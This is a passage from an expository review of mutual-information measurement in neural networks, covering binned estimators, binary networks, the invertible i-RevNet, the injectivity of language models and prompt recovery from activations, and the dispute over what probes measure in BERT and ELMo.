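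The width of a layer has a similar effect. With 30 bins per neuron, two neurons have 900 combinations, so the estimate can't exceed 9.8 bits, while the estimate for a following layer of 12 neurons can reach the full 12 bits of the inputs used in 2017. Geiger cites a network in which a 12-neuron layer had a higher estimate throughout training than the two-neuron layer before it.

Estimates of label information can be badly wrong too. In another study that Geiger reviews, a noise-based estimator put the label information in the last layer at about 1 bit, although the network recognised 96.9% of MNIST digits. Fano's inequality implies that this accuracy requires at least about 3.0 bits.

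Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, report that label information grows reliably with depth in VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But each layer of VGG-16 receives only the previous layer's output, so its true label information can't grow with depth. One of their VGG-16 networks classified 79.4% of validation images correctly, so its output must contain at least 1.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class. The first convolution's output must contain at least as much, although the estimates show early layers as only weakly informative.

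Issitt and colleagues found an increase because they measured the class information visible in coarse averages, which is closer to accessibility than to mutual information. They averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image and sorted the averages into 20 bins, which discards the spatial arrangement and the fine detail. In the ResNets, they took some of the measurements on the correction r(x) alone rather than on a full state. They acknowledge that histograms work poorly in high dimensions, and treat their figures only as relative comparisons.

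Such estimates can still identify useful features. When Issitt and colleagues removed the six to eight channels of VGG-16 with the highest estimated information about a class, accuracy on that class fell by roughly 1.5 to 2%. Removing the same number of random or low-scoring channels lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3%.

### Binary networks

If every activation is either 0 or 1, input information is the entropy of the pattern of activations. It can't exceed one bit per neuron, and measuring it requires no bins or added noise. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used such networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* to test whether compression occurs and whether it helps.

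Too few samples can still make an entropy estimate too low. Twenty neurons that behave like independent fair coins have an entropy of 20 bits, but an estimate from the pattern frequencies in 1,000 samples can't exceed 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to ten neurons, and that the roughly 800 held-out inputs of the 2017 task are enough for layers of up to seven. They note that an earlier study of binary networks used layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns.

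The experiments used 375 networks trained on the 2017 task, MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. All the experiments showed some compression, and in most of them the final information about the input was at least 25% below its maximum. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, a layer of ten neurons ended with slightly more than the 3.3 bits needed to specify one of ten digits. The network's accuracy implies that at least about 3.0 of those bits were about the label, so the layer had discarded nearly everything except the digit's identity, and no later decoder could recover what was lost.

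Tishby and Zaslavsky had this kind of representation in mind, but it did not reliably go with better generalisation. Nothnagel and Geiger compared final input information with accuracy in 19 combinations of data set, network type and layer. Less input information went with significantly higher accuracy in 4 of them, as the theory predicts, and with significantly lower accuracy in 12, though 2 of those 12 involved layers too wide for reliable estimates. The rank correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

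A layer can retain little information about its input because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has also dropped information about the label. Nothnagel and Geiger think the second explanation applies to many networks that underfit, meaning they have not learned the task well. The networks in each comparison also differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can affect information and accuracy separately, so the correlations do not show the effect of compression alone.

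The results do not support a universal late phase of compression either. In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted in detail, input information was highest at the first epoch, because random initial weights already produce varied binary patterns. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, input information fell early, before label information had risen much. Compression does not always occur in binary networks. Geiger's review describes a study by Nguyen and Choi in which input and label information both rose throughout training. The networks had binary neurons that fire at random, and Nguyen and Choi could calculate the information exactly.

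### How much of its own input a layer preserves

Layers in ordinary image classifiers are far too wide for these methods. One substitute is the share of a convolution's own input that the linear decoders of Spiridonov and colleagues can rebuild. For filters that cover more than one position, this share fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine ImageNet networks, but it ended at 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

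The measure is local. It compares a layer's output with that layer's input, not with the image, so a late layer can score close to 1 even if its input has already lost most of the image's detail. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the last convolution scored 0.98, against 0.75 in one trained on CIFAR-100. Spiridonov and colleagues found practically the same average difference between the two networks when they gave the probed layers random weights, which suggests that the difference came from the inputs those layers received. Because the CIFAR-10 network had only ten classes to distinguish, its inputs to these layers probably varied in fewer directions and were therefore easier to rebuild.

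The measure also depends on the decoder. For the tanh neuron in the table, the best linear reconstruction of the input explains 98% of the input's variance at w = 0.2 but only 60% at w = 2, although the activation determines the input exactly in both cases. Spiridonov and colleagues checked their score on tiny binary image patches, for which they could compute mutual information directly. With the best possible decoder, the score ranked the encodings almost as mutual information did (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement was weaker with restricted decoders.

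Comparing trained weights with random ones also separates the effect of training a layer from the effect of its design. Averaged over the layers of each network, trained weights changed the score by between −0.10 and +0.04 relative to random ones, and lowered it in 10 of 13 networks (the nine above and four trained on the CIFAR data sets). These differences are small compared with the fall from 1.0 to 0.4 or less, so training explains little of a layer's low score.

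## Networks that lose no information: an invertible classifier and large language models

Most of the networks discussed so far may lose information from one layer to the next, so a drop in a probe's score can reflect lost information, lower accessibility, or both. This ambiguity is largely absent in an image classifier designed with invertible layers and in ordinary large language models. A recent theorem shows that the layers of these language models almost never give two different texts the same activations.

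### An invertible image classifier

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested the belief that image classifiers work well because they gradually discard irrelevant detail. They built a network that cannot discard anything before its final step. Each block splits its state into two halves, x_j and x̃_j, and computes

x_{j+1} = S(x̃_j)

x̃_{j+1} = x_j + F(x̃_j).

F is a stack of three convolutions, with batch normalisation and a ReLU before each. S either does nothing or moves the values in each 2-by-2 square of the image into four separate channels, so that the image shrinks but no value disappears. The block runs backwards as follows:

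x̃_j = S⁻¹(x_{j+1})

x_j = x̃_{j+1} − F(x̃_j).

The inverse first recovers x̃_j, then applies F to it again and subtracts the result. It never has to undo F, so F can discard any amount of information. Feistel ciphers, a family of encryption schemes, use a similar construction.

Two such blocks can make XOR linearly separable without merging inputs or adding dimensions. Let the two halves be the two bits, x_0 = x1 and x̃_0 = x2, and let S be the identity. In the first block, F returns its input unchanged. In the second, F(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), which maps 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 0.

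| Input (x1, x2) | State after block 1 | State after block 2 | Score 2x̃_2 − x_2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The four inputs stay distinct at every stage, so the input information remains 2 bits. Linear accessibility is still 0 after the first block, which is linear, and rises to 1 bit after the second.

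For ImageNet, Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of the invertible classifier. In the bijective version, every layer has 150,528 numbers, as many as the input image. The injective version pads its input with zeros, which makes its layers about twice as large. Both build on RevNet, an earlier design that has some non-invertible steps.

| Network | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
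| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 26.7% | 29 million |

The injective version matches ResNet's accuracy but has about seven times as many parameters. The bijective version is about the same size as ResNet and misclassifies 2% more of the images. Invertibility may therefore reduce accuracy at a given size, although Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and expect more tuning to narrow the gap.

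In practice, running the bijective network backwards from its last state recovered the images with a relative error of 3×10⁻⁶, close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The network loses information only in the final classifier, which averages each feature over its 49 remaining positions and turns the resulting 3,072 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes.

### Contraction without loss

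The data processing inequality holds with equality at every block of i-RevNet, so the label information is constant. Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether the classes still become easier to separate with depth. Using about 120,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, they averaged each feature over the image and fitted two classifiers at each block. One was a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin. The other gave each image the label of the most similar training image. Both improved steadily with depth, in the bijective i-RevNet and in ResNet, and most sharply in the last three layers. At the end, the linear classifier was slightly more accurate than the network itself, which reached 77%.

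Averaging complicates the comparison, as it did for Alain and Bengio, and the number of averaged features grows from 12 to 3,072. The last increase comes at layer 285 of 300, so it does not explain the jump in the last three layers. Averaging is linear, so a linear probe on the full last state could do at least as well as the one on its averages. For the early layers, the scores are only lower bounds on what a linear probe could do with all 150,528 numbers, so the size of the gain in the full state is uncertain.

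Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to contraction. They measured how far small changes to an image move the network's last state, and found that the distance depends greatly on the direction of the change. For a typical image, the 1,000 most sensitive directions account for 80% of the total squared movement, the top 10,000 account for 97%, and the other 140,528 share the remaining 3%. A change along one of the top 1,000 directions therefore moves the last state about 60 times as far, on average, as an equal change along one of the weakest 140,528. The network shrinks most of the variation between images without erasing any of it, and the inverse enlarges it again.

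The directions that remain large are the ones useful for classification. When Jacobsen and colleagues kept only the directions in which the averaged final features varied most, accuracy fell noticeably only when they kept fewer than about 200. They also mixed the last states of two images in varying proportions and inverted the mixtures back into images. Most were noisy but recognisable, and some sequences looked like an object rotating in three dimensions. This fits DiCarlo and Cox's idea of flattened object manifolds, in which identity becomes easy to read while information about pose is preserved.

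Linear accessibility can therefore rise without any loss of information, even in a network that classifies photographs about as well as a standard one. A network can also generalise without discarding information, contrary to the information bottleneck theory that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested in 2017.

Some ordinary layers are injective too. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for injectivity in layers that add a correction to their input, h + δ(h). The condition is that the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs, with L below 1. The outputs are then at least 1 − L times as far apart as the inputs, so different inputs always give different outputs. A layer that doesn't meet the condition can lose all information about its input. For example, if δ(h) = −h, every output is zero. Standard training does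 not enforce the condition in language models, so the claim that they are injective rests on a different argument.

### Why language models almost never merge two prompts

Several steps in a transformer merge different vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, so two vectors that differ only by the same constant in every entry come out the same. But a language model's input is text, and there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study the map from such texts to the vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They prove that in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most large language models, this map is injective with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

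The proof, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, depends on a property of real-analytic functions, which are functions that equal a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in a plane. For example, a single tanh neuron with weight w outputs tanh(w) for the input 1 and tanh(2w) for the input 2. These outputs are equal only at w = 0, which is one point on the line of possible weights. A ReLU neuron, which is not real-analytic, outputs 0 for both inputs at every negative weight, which is half the line.

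The argument for a whole transformer has four steps:

1. Embeddings, attention, layer normalisation and the usual activation functions are all real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, the squared distance between their last-token vectors, ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖², is therefore a real-analytic function of θ.
2. This distance is not zero for all weights. If the prompts differ in their last token, suitable weights simply pass that token through. If they first differ earlier, suitable weights make the last position attend almost entirely to the place where they differ.
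3. The weights that merge a given pair therefore have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the weights that merge any pair at all also have measure zero, and random initial weights almost surely avoid them.
4. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map on the weights. Except on a set of measure zero, it can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. After any finite number of steps, the weights still almost surely avoid the ones that merge prompts.

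Goldfeld and colleagues' argument about tanh networks has the same form, with flat slices of the space of weights in place of curved ones.

The result extends to earlier layers by the data processing inequality. If the prompt can be recovered from the final vector, it can also be recovered from the full set of token vectors at any earlier layer, because the network computes the final vector from them. For the last token's vector alone, von Strauss (2025) proves in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same vector for every choice of weights, or all prompts have different vectors for almost every choice. The embedding layer is in the first case because its last vector depends only on the last token and its position.

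### Collision searches and exact recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No two prompts had the same vector in any layer of any model. The smallest distances they found were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
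|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Nikolaou and colleagues give 1.274 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and about 1.14 for Mistral-7B, so these figures are best taken as orders of magnitude. All of them are far above their threshold of 10⁻⁶ for a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

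In a harder test on two models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting vectors per model. They again found no collisions.

The vectors stay distinct even when the next token is the same. Nikolaou and colleagues placed each of 10,000 different 50-token passages before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model's next word is "dog" whichever passage comes first. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 6.2 apart. A layer that kept only the information needed to predict the next token, the ideal under information bottleneck theory, would have merged them.

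Von Strauss also found that distances grow with depth in Llama and Qwen models, but traced the growth largely to the vectors getting longer. When he divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, they stayed roughly stable. Growing distances therefore do not by themselves show that deeper layers keep prompts apart better. They are not evidence of rising linear accessibility either, because a linear probe can offset an overall change of scale by adjusting its weights.

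To show that the information is recoverable, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at one layer. In a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. SipIt therefore starts at the first position, tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average.

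SipIt requires the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last token's vector alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### What equality implies for probes

If every layer identifies the prompt, then for any property Y of the prompt

I(Y;H_1) = I(Y;H_2) = … = I(Y;X).

The remaining uncertainty H(Y|H_k) is therefore also the same at every layer, so only the probe error can differ. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". If a linear probe for a one-bit property has an expected loss of 0.7 bits at layer 5 and 0.2 bits at layer 20, the 0.5-bit difference is entirely due to linear accessibility. If the loss instead rises at later layers, the property has become less linearly accessible.

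The equality also makes mutual information useless for comparing layers. In exact arithmetic, every layer of such a model contains full information about the prompt's grammar, its topic and the number of vowels in its third word. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) accepts the theorem and treats the geometry as the open question, particularly how the recoverable information lies relative to the directions the model uses for prediction.

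Some of that geometry resembles the contraction in i-RevNet. Nikolaou and colleagues appended 1,000 different tokens, one at a time, to each of 100 prompts and measured the resulting clouds of vectors in GPT-2 Small. From the first layer to the last, a cloud's estimated dimension fell from 20.8 to 16.4, while the smallest distance between any two of its vectors grew from 1.9 to 4.6.

The equality applies only to activations that a prompt has produced. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses the injectivity theorem to show that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states.

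### Finite precision and noisy readings

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones, so some sufficiently long prompts must share the same last-token vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers, which occupy 65,536 bits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. More prompts of 3,900 tokens are possible than vectors, so some of those prompts must share a vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this calculation does not show that meaningful texts collide.

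Collisions can come much sooner for repetitive prompts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the final last-token vector by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. Attention takes weighted averages, and one more copy of a token hardly changes the average of a long sequence. For example, if a model gave equal weight to one 0 and ninety-nine 1s, the average would be 0.9900. Another 1 would raise it to 0.9901, and bfloat16 stores both numbers as 0.98828125.

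In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference was already near the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. More varied digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because a distance can shrink towards zero while staying positive at every length. The result also concerns only the last vector, and the full layer still distinguishes the two sequences because one has an extra position. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that such over-mixing grows with both depth and length, and that transformers need to learn defences against it.

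Von Strauss tested rounding on about 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He found no collisions in bfloat16 or with the stored activations rounded to 8 bits per number. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they reduced the weights of three models to 4 bits, and the smallest distances in the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still keep prompts apart, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby vectors directly.

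Noise in the reading has a similar effect to rounding. Any disturbance shorter than half the smallest distance between vectors leaves every prompt identifiable, and von Strauss proves that no larger limit would be safe in general. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.001, so the limit there is 0.0005 for the total length of the disturbance across all 4,096 numbers in the vector.

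Suppose a reader sees each activation with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01. In the first layer, even the best possible decoder could then tell the closest pair of prompts apart only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the last layer, where the closest pair is 0.620 apart, it would almost never make a mistake. The information this reader gets about the prompt can therefore increase with depth. As with binned estimates, the data processing inequality does not forbid this, because the network does not compute its layers from the noisy readings. If the noise were proportional to the average length of the vectors at each layer, most of the last layer's advantage would probably disappear, given von Strauss's normalised distances.

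How much this matters depends on the property. If two copies of a program differ only in their final line breaks, noise that makes them hard to tell apart removes some information about the input, but none about the programming language. Noise is much more likely to affect a probe for the number of line breaks, or for the number of 1s in a long row. For ordinary prompts of moderate length and activations stored with at least 8 bits, the equality is a good approximation for most properties that researchers probe.

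### How far the theorem covers real models

Von Strauss examines the theorem's assumptions in the most detail and supports its main conclusion. The first assumption is that the activation functions are real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 model families, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use such functions. However, several of these families, such as Mixtral, also send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, and this discrete choice is not real-analytic, whatever the activation function.

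The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers training by plain gradient descent with step sizes below 1, including the version with random batches. Von Strauss extends the argument to an idealised form of Adam, a more common method, but leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice. Computers also store weights on a finite grid of values, which has measure zero. A theorem about all weights except a set of measure zero therefore does not strictly apply to any stored model.

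The theorem explains why collisions should be rare in models in use, but the evidence that they are rare comes from the searches, which cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts. The searches also suggest that training does not move the representations of different prompts closer together. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and found no systematic change in the normalised distances.

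### The cost of getting the information out

Recovering a prompt takes far more computation than applying a linear probe. SipIt needs the model's weights and runs the network again for every candidate token. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it tried about 270 candidates per position and took 549 seconds to recover ten tokens. In GPT-2 Small, recovery time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, so the depth of the layer makes little difference to SipIt, unlike to a linear probe.

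Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show that a slightly different reader can easily fail. They also started from the vectors at all positions in the last layer of GPT-2. For each position, they searched for a continuous vector that reproduced the observed activations, then chose a token close to it. With up to 1,000 search steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Twice as many steps and five times as many candidates raised this to 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token. In a comparison on 100 of the prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Most of the continuous search's errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The activations contained enough information to identify these words too, but the search settled on the wrong neighbour.

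Checking whether a text produced a given set of activations is much easier than finding that text. In the same experiments, the correct text reproduced the activations almost perfectly, while the error for a text with a mistake was about ten orders of magnitude larger. Decryption is often similar, since a wrong key usually produces obvious nonsense.

The search is harder still when the reader has only the model's output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the injectivity theorem to output probabilities, so that two different prompts almost surely lead to different distributions over responses. They instructed a Qwen model to love a particular animal and had it generate 10,000 number sequences. With unlimited data, only the original prompt would reach the lowest expected loss, so the sequences would identify the instruction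 exactly. But seven common search methods, given 20 attempts each, never found a prompt that named the animal. Hu and colleagues' own method succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, with wording close to the original.

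## Grammar in BERT: the dispute over what a probe measures

If the activations at every layer of a language model uniquely determine the input text, any grammatical information that a probe finds in a layer was already in the text. Between 2019 and 2022, computational linguists argued over what such a probe measures. They mainly studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and ELMo, a slightly older model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word.

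Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, fitted linear probes to the vectors of single words. A probe on BERT's best layer correctly identified the part of speech of 96.95% of the words in a newspaper corpus, compared with 90.49% for a probe on GloVe vectors, which represent a word identically in every sentence. The gap was wider for supertags, fine-grained grammatical categories that nearly determine a sentence's structure, at 93.67% for BERT and 71.58% for GloVe. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, compared four models against word embeddings on eight kinds of task, and found large gains for grammar and smaller ones for meaning. Their probe was nonlinear because it included an attention step and a two-layer network.

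Some of this gain comes from new information at the word's position, as in the earlier example of "love". The dispute was about the rest of the gain, and about whether a probe's success is evidence about the vectors at all.

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a powerful one might learn grammar from the labels and use the vectors only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with tags that no language model could have learned. Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags and keeps that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The probe can only memorise these tags word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

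On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer thus improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, which the probe had to memorise. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe still got 97.2% of the real tags right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

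Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Cover's count suggests why. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 activations, so a flat boundary with a bias can divide 1,000 points in general position in any way at all, and the thousand commonest words make up well over half of ordinary English text. (Each word is a cluster of points here, not a single one, so this is only a rough guide.)

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two recurrent layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because the word itself, a strong clue to its part of speech, is easier to identify there, and not because that layer represents grammar better.

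A more accurate probe can also be less selective. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3% and a selectivity of −0.7, while the simplest probe that compares pairs of words had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang conceded that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

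Pimentel and colleagues objected to the control tasks. They saw no reason to penalise memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. The random tags also remove all ambiguity. Each word always gets the same tag, so "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, and the ideal solution is a lookup table. In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, the less selective probe tended to mistake singular proper nouns ending in "s" for plurals. Hewitt and Liang thought this more powerful probe was combining misleading clues. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more powerful probes make fewer errors overall and are therefore less likely to mislead.

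Another objection is that control accuracy also depends on the vector, since a probe can look up a word's random tag only if the vector identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this, because the same linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

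### The strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues instead treated probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a vector and a tag. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest lower bound on that information, so they argued that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that contains the answer, because learning the task means learning to decode the answer from the representation.

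They then proved that this goal makes probing uninformative about BERT. Let S be a sentence and T the tag of one of its words. Under their uniqueness assumption, that no two sentences or positions share a vector, BERT has an inverse, which recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the data processing inequality twice then gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

The first and last terms are the same, so I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S). The later injectivity proof supports a similar assumption for left-to-right models, but not for BERT.

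A perfect probe would measure how much information sentences contain about their grammar, regardless of which network processed them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a system that assigns each sentence a different whole number. These numbers have exactly as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representations do, but they are far less useful.

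Pimentel and colleagues still tried to measure the information in practice, using eleven languages. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built partly from pieces of the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of different sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, for four of the languages.

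| Language | Words in training data | Part of speech, fastText | Part of speech, BERT | Dependency label, fastText | Dependency label, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.17 |

BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which state how a word relates to the word it depends on (as its subject, for example), BERT did better in all eleven. The largest gain was in English, at 12.2% of the label's entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT contains little more information about grammar than a simple baseline. However, the gains look small because they are divided by the label's total entropy. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves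 only 1.00 of the 4.48 bits unresolved, and BERT removes more than half of that remainder.

The negative gains cannot reflect the mutual information, because under the uniqueness assumption BERT's vector determines the word and so contains everything that fastText's vector does. Splitting each cross-entropy into true uncertainty and probe error gives

measured gain = true gain + fastText's probe error − BERT's probe error.

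For Turkish parts of speech, the measured gain was −0.13 bits, so the probe on BERT must have had at least 0.13 bits more error than the probe on fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. Such errors can be large. Another of their baselines, which gave each Turkish word its own arbitrary vector, left 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so in principle they contain the same information. But with fastText, a probe can use a familiar ending to classify an unfamiliar word, which helps a great deal in Turkish because the language has so many suffixes.

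Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to stop arguing about the size of probes and to define ease of extraction. They did not attempt a definition, but mentioned V-information as an existing candidate.

### Counting the cost of the probe

An invented language with three words lets us compare five later answers. The word "dog" is always a noun and makes up a quarter of the text, "eat" is always a verb and makes up another quarter, and "love" can be either and makes up the remaining half. Two independent fair bits describe the context, and "love" is a noun when exactly one of them is 1 and a verb otherwise. An early layer has four activations: one that is 1 for "dog", one that is 1 for "eat", and the two context bits. A late layer has three: the same two activations for the word, and the XOR of the context bits.

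The tag has 1 bit of entropy and each layer fully determines it, so the strongest probe would extract 1 bit from either layer. A linear probe extracts the full bit from the late layer but only half a bit from the early one, and that half bit comes entirely from the words "dog" and "eat".

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's complexity and its errors in bits. Suppose a sender knows the tags and a receiver has only the activations. The sender can use a probe to compress the tags, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include a description of it. The description length is the total number of bits in the message.

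Suppose that each weight takes 10 bits and that the sender has 1,000 tags to transmit. For the late layer, a linear probe with four weights (including the bias) takes 40 bits and leaves almost nothing else to send. For the early layer, a linear probe takes 50 bits and leaves half a bit per tag to send, for a total of 550 bits. A network with two ReLU units needs only 130 bits for its 13 weights, and it computes every tag. The description length is therefore about 130 bits for the early layer and 40 bits for the late layer. The 90-bit difference stays the same however many tags there are.

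Nobody pays a fixed price per weight in practice. Voita and Titov used two kinds of code. The variational code treats each weight as uncertain and charges for the divergence between its distribution and a prior that sender and receiver have agreed on, so weights that need little precision are cheap. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on them, use it to encode the next block of labels, and retrain on everything sent so far:

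length = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i+1),

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next. A probe that learns quickly from few examples produces a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated the control experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. The lengths here are in kilobits and are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
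|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags is nearly twice as long. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was not shorter in any of them. The variational code also removes units that the probe does not need. On the first recurrent layer, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

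ELMo's first recurrent layer scores better than the second on description length but worse on selectivity. These results are compatible because anything in a layer that helps predict the tag, including the word's identity, improves its description length score, while selectivity subtracts the probe's ability to exploit that identity.

The method also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. On dependency labels, Voita and Titov's probe reached 94.0% accuracy on the first recurrent layer of a trained ELMo and 90.3% when the recurrent layers had random weights. The online code lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits, respectively.

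Description length depends on the agreed prior, just as the figures for the invented language depend on the assumption of 10 bits per weight. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe. They propose training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity, rather than combining the two into one score. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the curve.

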